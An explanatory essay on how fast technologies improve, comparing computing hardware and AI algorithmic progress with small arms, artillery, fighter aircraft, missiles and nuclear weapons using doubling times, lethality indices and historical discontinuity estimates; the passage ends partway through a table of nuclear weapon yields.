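# How Fast Software Improves Compared with Hardware and Weapons

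## What does it mean for a technology to improve at a certain rate?

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that software improves faster than hardware, and faster than any weapon of the past. They conclude that governments and armed forces will have less time to prepare for AI than they had for earlier military inventions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, observes in a paper on international security that rebuilding the security order around earlier powerful technologies took decades of work and "a great degree of luck". Historical records can settle at least part of the claim about speed. Whether faster progress means more danger is a further question.

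Comparing a rifle with a computer program requires a common way to express progress. A capability is what a technology can do, scored by a stated measure such as range, explosive yield, speed or success at a task. The performance measure is the quantity plotted over time to show progress, such as calculations per dollar for computers or explosive energy per kilogram for bombs.

### Growth rates and doubling times

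On many such plots the measure grows by roughly the same proportion each year, which is what exponential growth means. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) concludes from 53 technologies that costs tend to fall exponentially, at rates that differ between technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) disagrees with Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has spoiled people into expecting it. In its data on 62 technologies, even beer production and offshore gas pipelines improve exponentially, only more slowly. If this is right, computing stands out for how fast it improves rather than for improving exponentially. However, the exponential fit ranges from very good to rather poor, and many of the series are short.

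The formula for exponential growth is

Q(t) = Q₀ × exp(kt)

where Q₀ is the performance at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the yearly rate. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, define k as the slope of the line that appears when the natural logarithm of performance goes on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal one. Two conversions follow from the formula:

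- Each year multiplies performance by exp(k).
- Performance doubles when exp(kt) equals 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by k.

Here are three rates from an early version of a study that used United States patents to estimate how fast technologies improve:

- A k of 2.8 per cent (0.028) multiplies performance by 1.028 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.028, or about 25 years.
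- A k of 36.5 per cent (0.365) multiplies performance by 1.44 a year, with a doubling time of about 1.9 years.
- A k of 229 per cent (2.29) multiplies performance by nearly 10 a year. The doubling time is 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months.

The rate k describes growth that compounds continuously, so the gains made in January are themselves growing by February. The last rate, 229 per cent, therefore means improvement by a factor of about 9.9 each year. If the growth were added only once, at the end of the year, the factor would be 3.3. For a slow technology, both calculations give about 1.028. For the fastest one, the once-a-year calculation is too low by a factor of three after one year and nine after two.

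It is not always clear whether a published percentage is k or the yearly rise. The MIT News article *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives the rate for computer chips as 36.5 per cent in a caption and 42 per cent in a quotation, without explaining the difference. A k of 36.5 per cent is a yearly rise of 44 per cent, so a mix of the two conventions might explain most of the gap, though 44 does not exactly match 42.

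### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a statement about manufacturing costs. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, pointed out that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until too many chips come out faulty. At any given time, some number of components per chip therefore gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it was roughly doubling every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. He was not measuring the chip's speed or the most complex chip that anyone could build.

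According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore slowed the expected pace in 1975 to a doubling every two years, partly because newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. This cut k from 69 per cent to 35 per cent. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for the hypothesis that any given technology improves exponentially with time.

Wright's law is older and puts something else on the horizontal axis. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright showed that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell as the total number built went up. As a formula,

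C = C₀ × P^(−w)

where C₀ is the cost of the first unit, P is cumulative production (every unit made so far) and w sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of P cuts the cost by the same percentage, the learning rate. For solar panels Our World in Data puts the learning rate at 20 per cent, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32. As Basnet and Magee note, Wright looked at better manufacturing of one fixed design, whereas Moore compared a succession of new designs.

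The two laws have different practical implications. If progress depends only on the calendar, a government that doubles its order for aircraft gains nothing in the rate of improvement. If progress comes from production, the larger order itself brings costs down sooner. In past data, however, it is hard to tell which law is at work. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that P = P₀ × exp(gt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

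C = C₀ × P₀^(−w) × exp(−wgt)

which is an exponential fall in cost with time, at a yearly rate of w times g. To take an invented case, if the world's stock of solar panels ever made doubled every two years, g would be 0.35 and the cost would fall at about 11 per cent a year, halving in a little over six years. Someone who plotted cost against time would see Moore's law, and someone who plotted it against production would see Wright's.

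The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that it holds in practice. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology they examined, and the value of w they measured was close to the one Sahal's argument predicts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached the same result with a different statistical model. They also give reasons not to treat production as the cause. A falling price can raise demand and therefore production, and other researchers have found technologies that improved a good deal with little accumulated production experience.

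When a comparison includes software, it is more convenient to measure improvement against time than against cumulative production. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so it is unclear what to count as production.

### What a curve counts

Two curves for the same technology can differ because one tracks the best example ever built and the other tracks what is in service. A test pilot's speed record raises the first curve immediately, but the second rises only as squadrons replace their old aircraft. If equipment in service trails the record by a steady ten years, both curves have the same slope, but the gap between them is wider when k is larger. Records are therefore a poorer guide to what ordinary users have when a technology improves quickly. At 2.8 per cent a year, equipment in service performs about three-quarters as well as the best in existence, but at 36.5 per cent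 it performs only about one thirty-eighth as well.

A curve may also rise because people bought more hardware, even if the hardware didn't improve. An army that fires twice as many shells delivers twice the explosive energy with no advance in explosives. In computing, the usual measure of better hardware is price-performance, the amount of computation that one dollar of equipment buys. Total computation is spending multiplied by price-performance, so the yearly growth rates of the two add. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory's budget doubles every year (k of 69 per cent) while price-performance doubles every two years (k of 35 per cent). Its total computation grows at 104 per cent and doubles every eight months, but two-thirds of that growth comes from spending. The budget can't keep doubling every year indefinitely, even if engineers keep improving the chips.

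The results from a given amount of computation can also change. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a chain in which money buys computation at the current price-performance, and algorithms, the methods a program follows, turn that computation into results. Algorithmic progress, the software part of total progress, means doing more with a fixed amount of computation through better methods or better data. Total progress also includes cheaper chips and larger budgets, so rapid improvement in AI systems does not by itself show that software improves quickly.

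### Effective compute

Researchers express algorithmic progress in units of computing, which lets them add it to the growth in hardware. Effective compute is the computing used, multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Most work on it concerns training, the stage at which an AI model learns from data:

- In year one, training a model to a certain test score takes 100 units of computing.
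- In year two, a better method reaches that score with 50 units, so 100 units now count as 200 units of effective compute.

If the computing needed for a fixed result halves every year, effective compute doubles every year even if the hardware stays the same, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early estimate of how growth in computing and gains in algorithms combine. Hernandez and Brown started from a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018 in the computing used for the largest AI experiments. They estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold over the same years, which implies a 25-fold gain in efficiency. That is about 18 doublings from more computing and fewer than five from better algorithms. They regarded their efficiency figure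 as conservative and declined to say whether hardware or algorithms had mattered more. The 300,000-fold increase also includes larger budgets as well as better chips.

The size of the efficiency gain can change noticeably depending on which result stays fixed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, stresses that effective compute is always relative to a chosen performance measure, and that it tracks risk only as well as that measure does. For example, Hernandez and Brown measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Erdil and Besiroglu objected that this was a low bar, and that a higher one would have shown faster algorithmic progress.

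### Why doublings are not interchangeable

Nagy and colleagues say that no single number can capture the performance of a technology. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a cost, and one car may be faster while another is cheaper. The same problem affects every comparison between a weapon and a program. Nagy and colleagues used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it applies to many technologies, but they called this approach crude.

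If a missile's range goes from 500 to 1,000 miles and an AI system's test score goes from 40 to 80 per cent, both have doubled. The missile's range can keep doubling until it can reach any point on Earth, when further range has no military use, but the test score can't double again because the test ends at 100. A score of 80 per cent also doesn't mean twice the ability of 40 per cent. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who guesses every answer gets about 25 per cent. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent looks trivial, but it halves the number of mistakes.

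Even for the missile alone, the rate depends on which measure the analyst plots. The area a missile can threaten grows roughly with the square of its range, over distances short enough to ignore the curve of the Earth. A k of 2.8 per cent in range is therefore a k of 5.6 per cent in area, and the doubling time drops from about 25 years to about 12. Whenever one measure is a power of another, the exponent multiplies the yearly rate, so an analyst can to some extent make a weapon's improvement look fast or slow by choosing the measure.

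Moore's 1965 article forecast two different rates of improvement for the same chips over the same years. He expected the most economical number of components on a chip to keep doubling about once a year, and the cost of each component to fall to a tenth in five years, which is a halving every 18 months.

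## How fast have weapons improved over the long run?

Weapons have no standard performance measure like calculations per dollar. A longbow of about 1180 shot five arrows a minute. The British Brown Bess musket of 1722 fired three balls a minute, but each ball left the barrel with about 30 times the energy of an arrow. A modern M27 assault rifle fires 700 rounds a minute, each with half the energy of the musket ball. Any estimate of the long-run rate of improvement therefore depends on how an analyst combines qualities such as rate of fire and energy into one number.

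### Eight centuries of small arms

In *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), Kott, Perconti and Leslie of the US Army Research Laboratory looked for a long-run rate of improvement in the weapons of foot soldiers. They gathered data on more than 120 weapons, mostly West European and American, from medieval bows to assault rifles. For each one they recorded the muzzle velocity (V, in metres per second), maximum effective range (D, in metres), projectile mass (M, in kilograms) and maximum rate of fire (R, in shots per minute).

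They then fitted two things together: the weight of each attribute in a composite score, and the curve that the score follows over time. They tried five curves. The first was a plain exponential, in which the score grows by a constant percentage a year. In the next three the percentage itself rises over time. The fifth had one constant rate up to 1832 and another afterwards, because several major inventions, such as the percussion cap and the Minié ball (a bullet that made rifles quick to load), date from around then. The version they preferred has this composite:

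F = 0.0000011 × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

On this scale the longbow scores about 29, the Brown Bess about 1,100 and the M27 about 1.1 million. The handgonne, an early gun of about 1350, scores only 5, because it fired one ball every two minutes and had a third of the longbow's range. The curve that goes with the composite is

log₁₀ F = 1.0 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)²

A doubling of F adds 0.301 to its logarithm. In any given year the logarithm rises by 2 × 0.00000827 × (year − 1200), so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by that amount, or roughly 18,200 / (year − 1200). This gives:

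- about 61 years in 1500
- about 30 years in 1800
- about 23 years in 2000, which is a k of 3 per cent.

These doubling times depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The data only determine how large the exponents are relative to each other. Multiplying all four by the same number changes the curve's steepness but not how closely the weapons fit it. Kott and colleagues set the velocity exponent at 2 so that the composite would contain the projectile's kinetic energy, which is half of M × V². They could equally have set the range exponent at 1, so that a weapon with twice the range scored twice as high. Every exponent would then shrink by a factor of 2.35, and the doubling time in 2000 would rise from 23 years to about 53.

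On any scale, the doubling time in 1500 is 2.7 times the doubling time in 2000. This acceleration depends on which of the five curves is right, and the evidence on that is weaker than the formula suggests. The plain exponential accounts for 94.2 per cent of the variation in the data, the preferred curve for 95.5 per cent and the curve with a break in 1832 for 96.1 per cent. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) accept in *Anticipating the Next Technology*, the published version of the study, that the five differ relatively little in fit. They rejected the plain exponential because it gave the rate of fire almost no weight, which seemed implausible after centuries of effort to make guns fire faster. They rejected the curve with the 1832 break partly because it was worse at forecasting later weapons from earlier data.

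A break in the trend during the nineteenth century still seems plausible. The preferred curve implies a 27-fold improvement between 1700 and 1850, but the British army used versions of the same musket, the Brown Bess, for most of that period.

Kott and colleagues also leave open whether their composite measures performance. They call it a "figure of regularity" and warn that raising it doesn't by itself produce a better weapon. Some of the regularity comes from their method, because they chose the weights that make the historical trend look smoothest.

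The newest rifles may have fallen behind the trend. The data run to 2018, but the best weapon in them has a log score of 6.18, which the curve reached in about 1991. The curve reaches 6.97 in 2050, which is roughly six times the score of today's best weapon before taking logs. Kott and colleagues think known lines of research could deliver almost all of this improvement, but more than two-thirds of the gain they calculate comes from computerised aiming, which they assume could extend effective range by 70 per cent.

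### Dupuy's lethality index

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy started from how weapons kill instead of from a fitted curve. He set out his index in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a report for the US Army. The index for a weapon is the product of six factors:

- Rate of fire: the number of effective strikes in an hour under ideal conditions.
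- Targets per strike: the number of men one strike can hit, if each man stands in four square feet of ground.
- Relative effect: the chance that a hit puts a man out of action.
- Range: 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards.
- Accuracy: the chance that an aimed strike hits.
- Reliability: an allowance for misfires, duds and broken bowstrings.

For a longbow, this gives 100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 34. The arquebus, an early shoulder gun, hit harder but fired only 25 shots an hour and often misfired, so it scores 10. For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy multiplied the combined score of the weapons on board by the square root of the vehicle's speed, then added a bonus for its ability to survive hits.

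| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus | 10 |
| Flintlock musket, 18th century | 47 |
| Rifle, mid-19th century | 154 |
| Springfield rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| Machine gun, First World War | about 12,700 |
| 12-pounder cannon, 18th century | 3,970 |
| French 75 mm gun | 340,000 |
| Medium tank, Second World War | 2.2 million |

By this measure, an eighteenth-century soldier with a flintlock was little more than twice as lethal as a man with a sword. The Springfield rifle scored 17 times as high as the flintlock, a doubling about every 40 years. Artillery improved faster, with the index rising 86-fold from the French cannon of the 1760s to the French 75 mm gun of 1897, a doubling about every 20 years.

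Most of the rise in artillery comes from a single factor. Dupuy credited a solid cannonball with 12 men per shot and an exploding shell with 675, on the assumption that the men stood shoulder to shoulder. By the twentieth century they no longer did. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization compared the ground that 100,000 men occupied in four periods with the total index of their weapons:

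| Period | Area (square miles) | Total index (millions) | Index per square mile (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 8.05 | 5.5 | 0.68 |
| American Civil War | 10.3 | 14.3 | 1.39 |
| First World War | 140 | 232.8 | 1.66 |
| Second World War | 1,727 | 1,280.5 | 0.74 |

Between Napoleon's time and the Second World War, the firepower of such a force rose 233-fold, but the area it occupied rose 215-fold, so lethality per square mile rose by less than a tenth. Lethality per square mile was higher in the Civil War and the First World War, which Dupuy read as a sign that tactics had not yet caught up with weapons.

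Casualty rates roughly fit this account. In a typical Napoleonic battle, 15 to 20 per cent of an army was killed or wounded. The figure for the Second World War is 18 per cent, though it comes only from intense fighting in Normandy in July 1944. In the sixteenth century, when weapons were far weaker, the losing side lost about 40 per cent of its army.

The index also predicts battlefield results poorly for individual weapons. It rates the mid-nineteenth-century rifle at about three times the flintlock, but when Dupuy divided casualties by the number of weapons in eight battles from each period, he found the Civil War rifle only 1.84 times as deadly as the Napoleonic musket. Napoleonic cannon killed or wounded 3.4 times as many men per gun as Civil War cannon, because longer-range rifles kept the armies further apart. These are rough estimates. Dupuy had to guess what share of the casualties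 each weapon caused, and he described the constant in his range formula as somewhat arbitrary.

Evidence beyond the index also supports the main finding that soldiers spread out as weapons become deadlier. *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat* (Lawrence 1996) also describes dispersion as still increasing. The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, says he thought fear was the main cause, since soldiers scatter to survive. The institute adds that robots feel no fear and are expendable, so cheap ones might bring massed formations back. If so, dispersion, which offset most of a 233-fold increase in firepower, may be less effective in future.

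### Aircraft speed and missile accuracy

Aircraft speed needs no composite, and its history has a clear shape. The defence analyst Alach (2008), in *Slowing Military Change*, compared American fighters by the year in which they entered service:

| Fighter | Year | Top speed (km/h) | Weapons load (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-26 | 1933 | 377 | 91 |
| P-40 | 1940 | 609 | 682 |
| F-84 | 1947 | 1,119 | 2,727 |
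| F-4 | 1961 | 2,415 | 5,682 |
| F-15 | 1975 | 3,019 | 4,091–10,909 |
| F/A-18 | 1982 | 2,190 | 6,227 |

The top speed of fighters doubled about every ten years from 1933 to 1961. It rose fastest from 1945 to 1956, when the jet engine helped raise it from 720 to 2,125 km/h, a doubling every seven years. The F/A-18 of 1982 was slower than the F-4 of 1961. Had the 1945 to 1956 pace continued, a fighter in 1982 would have flown at about 27,000 km/h, close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit. The speed record for jets also levelled off. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set it in 1976 at about 3,530 km/h, and no crewed jet has officially beaten it since.

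Between the P-26 and the F-4, fighters' weapons load doubled about every five years, twice as often as their speed.Designers' progress would therefore be underrated if measured by speed alone, even in the years when speed was rising quickly.

Missile accuracy kept improving after aircraft speed had levelled off. Engineers measure it by the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads should land. The actual figures were secret, but outside estimates put this radius at a mile or two for the first American intercontinental missiles, around 1960, and at roughly 100 metres for the Peacekeeper of 1986. Even starting from one mile, that is a 16-fold improvement in about 26 years, or a doubling of accuracy every six to seven years. Against a hardened underground silo, halving the miss distance has about the same effect as an eightfold increase in explosive yield, so the military gain was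 larger than the 16-fold gain in accuracy.

Much of this progress came from better gyroscopes, accelerometers and onboard computers, and some came from better software. In the late 1970s the US Air Force made its Minuteman III missiles more accurate by improving the program in their guidance computers, without replacing the missiles. A comparison of software with weapons can't treat the two as entirely separate, because some weapons have been improving through software for decades.

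### What weapons cost

A weapon can also improve by becoming cheaper. The Second World War offers a rare chance to tell whether costs fall with experience (Wright's law) or simply with time (Moore's law). The American government ordered aircraft, ships and munitions for the war whether or not they had become cheaper, and production of different goods rose at very different times and speeds. In a 2022 study of this episode, the economists François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. A government can therefore expect larger orders to lower costs somewhat, but not to account for the whole decline.

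These savings came from making the same products repeatedly, but prices have risen sharply from one generation of aircraft to the next. In the 1980s Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, observed that the cost of a tactical aircraft had quadrupled about every ten years, or doubled about every five. He joked that in 2054 the entire US defence budget would buy a single aircraft.

Alach describes how rising aircraft prices lead to further increases. When an aircraft becomes too expensive, the government buys fewer, so the development cost is spread over fewer aircraft and each one costs more. He also cites a rule of thumb that 80 per cent of the capability of the best equipment is available for 20 per cent of its price. By that rule, armed forces that insist on the best pay 80 per cent of the price for the last 20 per cent of capability.

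Fighters' speed per dollar has fallen since the 1970s. This measure is unfair because buyers are paying for stealth and sensors, but each new generation of fighter still costs more than the last, while a dollar of computer equipment buys more calculation every year.

### Has military change slowed?

Alach argues that new military equipment now takes longer to arrive and improves less on its predecessor than the predecessor did on the model before. The P-51 Mustang went from a British request in April 1940 to operational flights in April 1942. Had it taken as long as the F-22, the stealth fighter that entered service in 2005, it would have become operational in 1964. American fighters of the 1950s to the early 1980s took roughly four to ten years from concept to service.

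Soviet and Russian tanks follow a similar pattern. The gap between the prototypes of successive models grew from five years in the 1960s to nine and then twelve. The distance a tank could drive on its internal fuel rose only from 450 km for the T-54 of 1949 to about 600 km for the T-90 of 1993. At that rate, it would take about a century to double.

Alach compares recent progress with bursts of rapid change such as the late nineteenth century, when new warships were out of date almost as soon as they were launched, and the 1940s and 1950s. He doesn't claim that progress has stopped, and he notes that it has sometimes been slower, as between 1700 and 1850, when the technology of land warfare hardly changed. He attributes the slowdown to several causes, including the end of the Cold War, larger procurement bureaucracies, rising costs and the limits of known materials. He recognises that the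 end of the Cold War can't be the whole explanation, because the slowdown began in the 1970s and continued through the large American defence budgets of the early 1980s.

The best reply to Alach is that he measured the wrong things. Speed, range and armour mattered most in the contest between the superpowers, and designers may have stopped trying to improve them because other qualities had become more useful. The F-22 is hard to detect on radar, which a table of top speeds can't show. Accurate missiles make the speed of the aircraft that launches them less important. Alach dates the first use of drones in war to 1991, and by the time he wrote there was a wide range of types.

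Alach anticipated this objection and answered that drones and similar systems were niche equipment, and that armed forces still built themselves around fighters, tanks and warships. His answer no longer holds for drones, which both sides in Ukraine have used in very large numbers since 2022. His evidence does support the narrower claim that the physical performance of the main fighting vehicles stopped improving quickly some decades ago.

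Alach made an exception for computers. The F-15 of 1975 had 64 kilobytes of memory and the F-22 of 2005 had about 300 megabytes, nearly 5,000 times as much, a doubling about every two and a half years. But the F-22's computers still lagged behind civilian ones. By his figures, the memory of an ordinary desktop computer grew from 1 megabyte in 1991 to 512 megabytes in 2005, doubling about every 19 months.

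## Were nuclear weapons and missiles exceptions to slow progress?

Small arms, artillery and aircraft took years or decades to double in performance, but two weapons seem to break this pattern. In August 1945 an American aircraft dropped Fat Man, a plutonium bomb that exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, a missile fast enough to cross the Atlantic in well under an hour. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has estimated how far each weapon departed from the earlier trend.

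### The jump in energy per kilogram

A discontinuity is a sudden advance, sized by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation:

1. A researcher judges whether the earlier data look linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential.
2. The researcher works out the yearly rate from the first and last points of the earlier trend, without fitting a line to the points in between.
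3. Dividing the jump by that rate gives the years of progress it represents.
4. Subtracting the years that really passed since the previous record gives the discontinuity.

For an exponential trend, the formula is

discontinuity = ln(new record / old record) / k − years since the old record

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it.

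The performance measure for explosives is energy per kilogram, with TNT set at 1. Gunpowder, which AI Impacts dates to about the year 800, scores 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before the atomic bomb, dates from 1942 and scores 1.85, while the Fat Man atomic bomb scores about 4,500.

- Between 800 and 1942 the logarithm rose by ln(1.85 / 0.5), or 1.308. Spread over 1,142 years, this is a k of 0.1146 per cent, with a doubling time of about 600 years.
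- The jump to Fat Man was ln(4,500 / 1.85), or 7.797.
- Dividing 7.797 by 0.001146 gives about 6,800 years. Taking away the three years from 1942 to 1945 makes almost no difference.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that nuclear weapons increased the energy per kilogram of explosives by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. According to Grace (2015) in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, energy per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once.

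Other reasonable choices also give jumps of thousands of years or more. Leaving out gunpowder gives more than 3,000 years, and using a linear trend gives 3.8 million. Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, was less efficient than Fat Man but would still score about 3,400, a jump of some 6,600 years. The comparison also understates the nuclear advantage, because it counts the whole weight of a nuclear bomb but only the filling of a conventional one. About half of Fat Man's 4,700 kg was ordinary high explosive used to squeeze the plutonium core, according to figures in the historian Wellerstein's *Kilotons per kilogram* (2013).

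Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress avoids one problem with weapons indices. If an analyst squares the performance measure, the logarithm of the jump and the earlier rate both double, so the number of years stays the same. But the method makes jumps look very large wherever earlier progress was slow. On the explosives trend, a chemical explosive 12 per cent better than the last would count as a century of progress. At the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, the 2,400-fold jump from hexanitrobenzene to Fat Man would take about 22 years.

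### The same bomb on a cost scale

Energy per kilogram matters to an air force because aircraft can carry only a limited weight. Delivering 20,000 tons of TNT in loads as heavy as Fat Man would have taken more than 4,000 flights. But Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggested that energy per dollar may be a better measure if the goal is to explode things cheaply. AI Impacts also expects cost-effectiveness to improve more smoothly than energy per kilogram, at least on some theories of why progress is gradual.

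In 2014 dollars, its estimates are:

| Explosive | Year | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT | 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, cost of one more | 1946 | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, average including development | 1946 | $111,000 |

The atomic bomb was no improvement on TNT in energy released per dollar. A kilogram of Fat Man released about 4,300 times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, but it cost about $71,000, some 6,200 times as much. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, spent 90 per cent of its budget on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium.

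The cost data are weak in several ways:

- The price of one more bomb rests on a single remembered remark. Just before the Nagasaki flight an admiral asked the pilot what the bomb cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. AI Impacts converts this to $335 million in 2014 money and divides by 20,000 tons.
- AI Impacts dates the TNT price to 1920, but its footnote cites congressional hearings on a 1918 spending bill. Consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so the earlier date would put TNT at nearly $14,000 a ton.
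- The TNT price covers only the material. A finished bomb also needs a casing and a fuse, so conventional bombs cost more per ton than the table suggests.

These problems could easily change whether TNT or the atomic bomb ranks as more cost-effective. They are unlikely to hide a cost improvement close to the 2,400-fold gain in energy per kilogram, because the prices would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands. AI Impacts doesn't calculate a discontinuity in cost, since it has no long series of earlier prices for comparison.

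Energy per dollar may have improved more gradually later. An American plan reported in 2013 would have provided 3,000 weapons for $60 billion, or about $400 per ton if each yielded 50 kilotons (equivalent to 50,000 tons of TNT). That is about 40 times cheaper than in 1946, which means the cost per ton halved about every 12 years. This estimate is very rough because some of the 3,000 were probably refurbished weapons and the 50-kiloton design was deliberately less powerful than the bomb it replaced.

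### Crossing the Atlantic

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* tracks the fastest speed at which a military payload could have crossed the Atlantic, whether or not anyone sent one. It finds six jumps of ten years or more:

| Year | Vehicle | Speed (knots) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
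| 1919 | Modified First World War bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor airliner | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation airliner | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The largest jump, Columbus's second voyage, is the least convincing because the trend before it is based on only two crossings, in about 999 and in 1492, which were almost equally slow. AI Impacts also left out the years from 1493 to 1841 for lack of data.

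The estimate that the R-7 missile represented more than 500 years of progress depends heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts assumed that aircraft speed rose linearly between 1937 and 1945, when the fastest crossing went from 138 to 288 knots, or about 18 knots a year. The missile added about 9,700 knots, which is more than 500 years of progress at that rate. If aircraft speed was instead growing exponentially, at 8.9 per cent a year, the same jump was worth only 40 years. Subtracting the 12 years that had passed leaves a discontinuity of just under 30 years. Assuming exponential growth also cuts the discontinuity for the 1919 flight from 351 years to about 100. Eight years of data can't show which shape was right, so the R-7 is a much less secure case than the atomic bomb.

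Uncertainty about the missile's speed matters less. AI Impacts estimates that it averaged at least 5,000 knots, and more likely 10,000. On the linear trend, the discontinuity would fall below 100 years only if the missile flew slower than 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow would land within 300 km of its launch site.

That last point also explains why the record jumped. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it must be very fast to reach another continent. Rockets could improve steadily for years without appearing in the series, and the first one with enough range to appear had to be far faster than an aircraft. Something similar happened in 1919, when aeroplanes, which had been getting faster since 1903, first had enough range to cross the ocean. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year advance in 1956.

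Intercontinental missiles have barely become faster since the first ones were built. A 2013 list puts the speed of one modern missile at about 13,000 knots, the speed originally planned for the R-7, the first intercontinental missile.

### How common are such jumps?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends. Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one of them:

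- the Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (height of structures)
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 (ship size)
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 (message speed)
- the Paris Gun, 1918 (altitude)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (travel speed)
- the George Washington Bridge, 1931 (length of span)
- nuclear weapons, 1945 (energy per kilogram)
- the intercontinental missile, 1957 (payload speed)
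- a new class of superconductor, 1987 (working temperature).

Three of the ten large jumps were weapons, but a large jump didn't always make a useful weapon. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose 42 km, a jump in altitude equal to 227 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they carried a small payload and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city.

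About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound for technologies in general, because it was looking for jumps. It collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google for images of abrupt graphs. It then chose trends partly because they seemed likely to contain a discontinuity and partly because data were easy to find. About 50 suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. Even in this selected group, a trend had on average only one large, robust jump per thousand years.

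A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, an online debate about AI, went through a less selective list of 50 technologies and thought a big discontinuity was plausible in 12 of them, including nuclear weapons, radar and rockets. The commenter judged these quickly, without calculating rates, and other readers disputed several. One pointed out that a new type of transistor on the list barely changed the trend in computation per dollar. Another noted that a jump somewhere in a technology's history is much more likely than a jump at one particular moment.

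AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012. The image-recognition trend covered only two years, so it is weak evidence. The method also makes jumps harder to find in fast-moving fields. If a measure doubles every two years, a new system must be about 32 times better than expected to count as ten years ahead.

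### Fifteen years of rapid growth

The first atomic bombs were crude. According to Wellerstein, only about 1.3 per cent of the uranium in Little Boy and about 15 per cent of the plutonium in Fat Man split. Designers soon improved fission bombs, and from 1952 they added fusion, in which light nuclei join. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases about 17 kilotons, while complete fusion of a kilogram of lithium deuteride releases about 50. These thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, raised yields by a factor of about a thousand, according to *Physics 150*, a UC Santa Barbara course.

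The table combines figures from Wellerstein and the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, with commonly published dates and details:

| Weapon | Year | Yield (kilotons) | Weight (kg) | Kilotons per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Boy | 1945 | 15 | 4,400 | 0.003 |
| Fat Man | 1945 | 20 | 4,700 | 0.004 |
| Mike (experimental device) | 1952 | 10,400 | 74,400 | 0.14 |
| Mk 17 | 1954 | 15,000–20,000 | 19,100 | 0.8–1.0 |
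| Mk 15 | 1955 | 3,800 | 3,200 | 1.2 |
| Mk 41 | 1960 | 25,000 | 4,800 | 5.2 |
| Tsar Bomba (Soviet), as tested | 1961 | 50,000 | 27,000 | 1.9 |
| W76 | 1978 | 100 | 164 | 0.6 |

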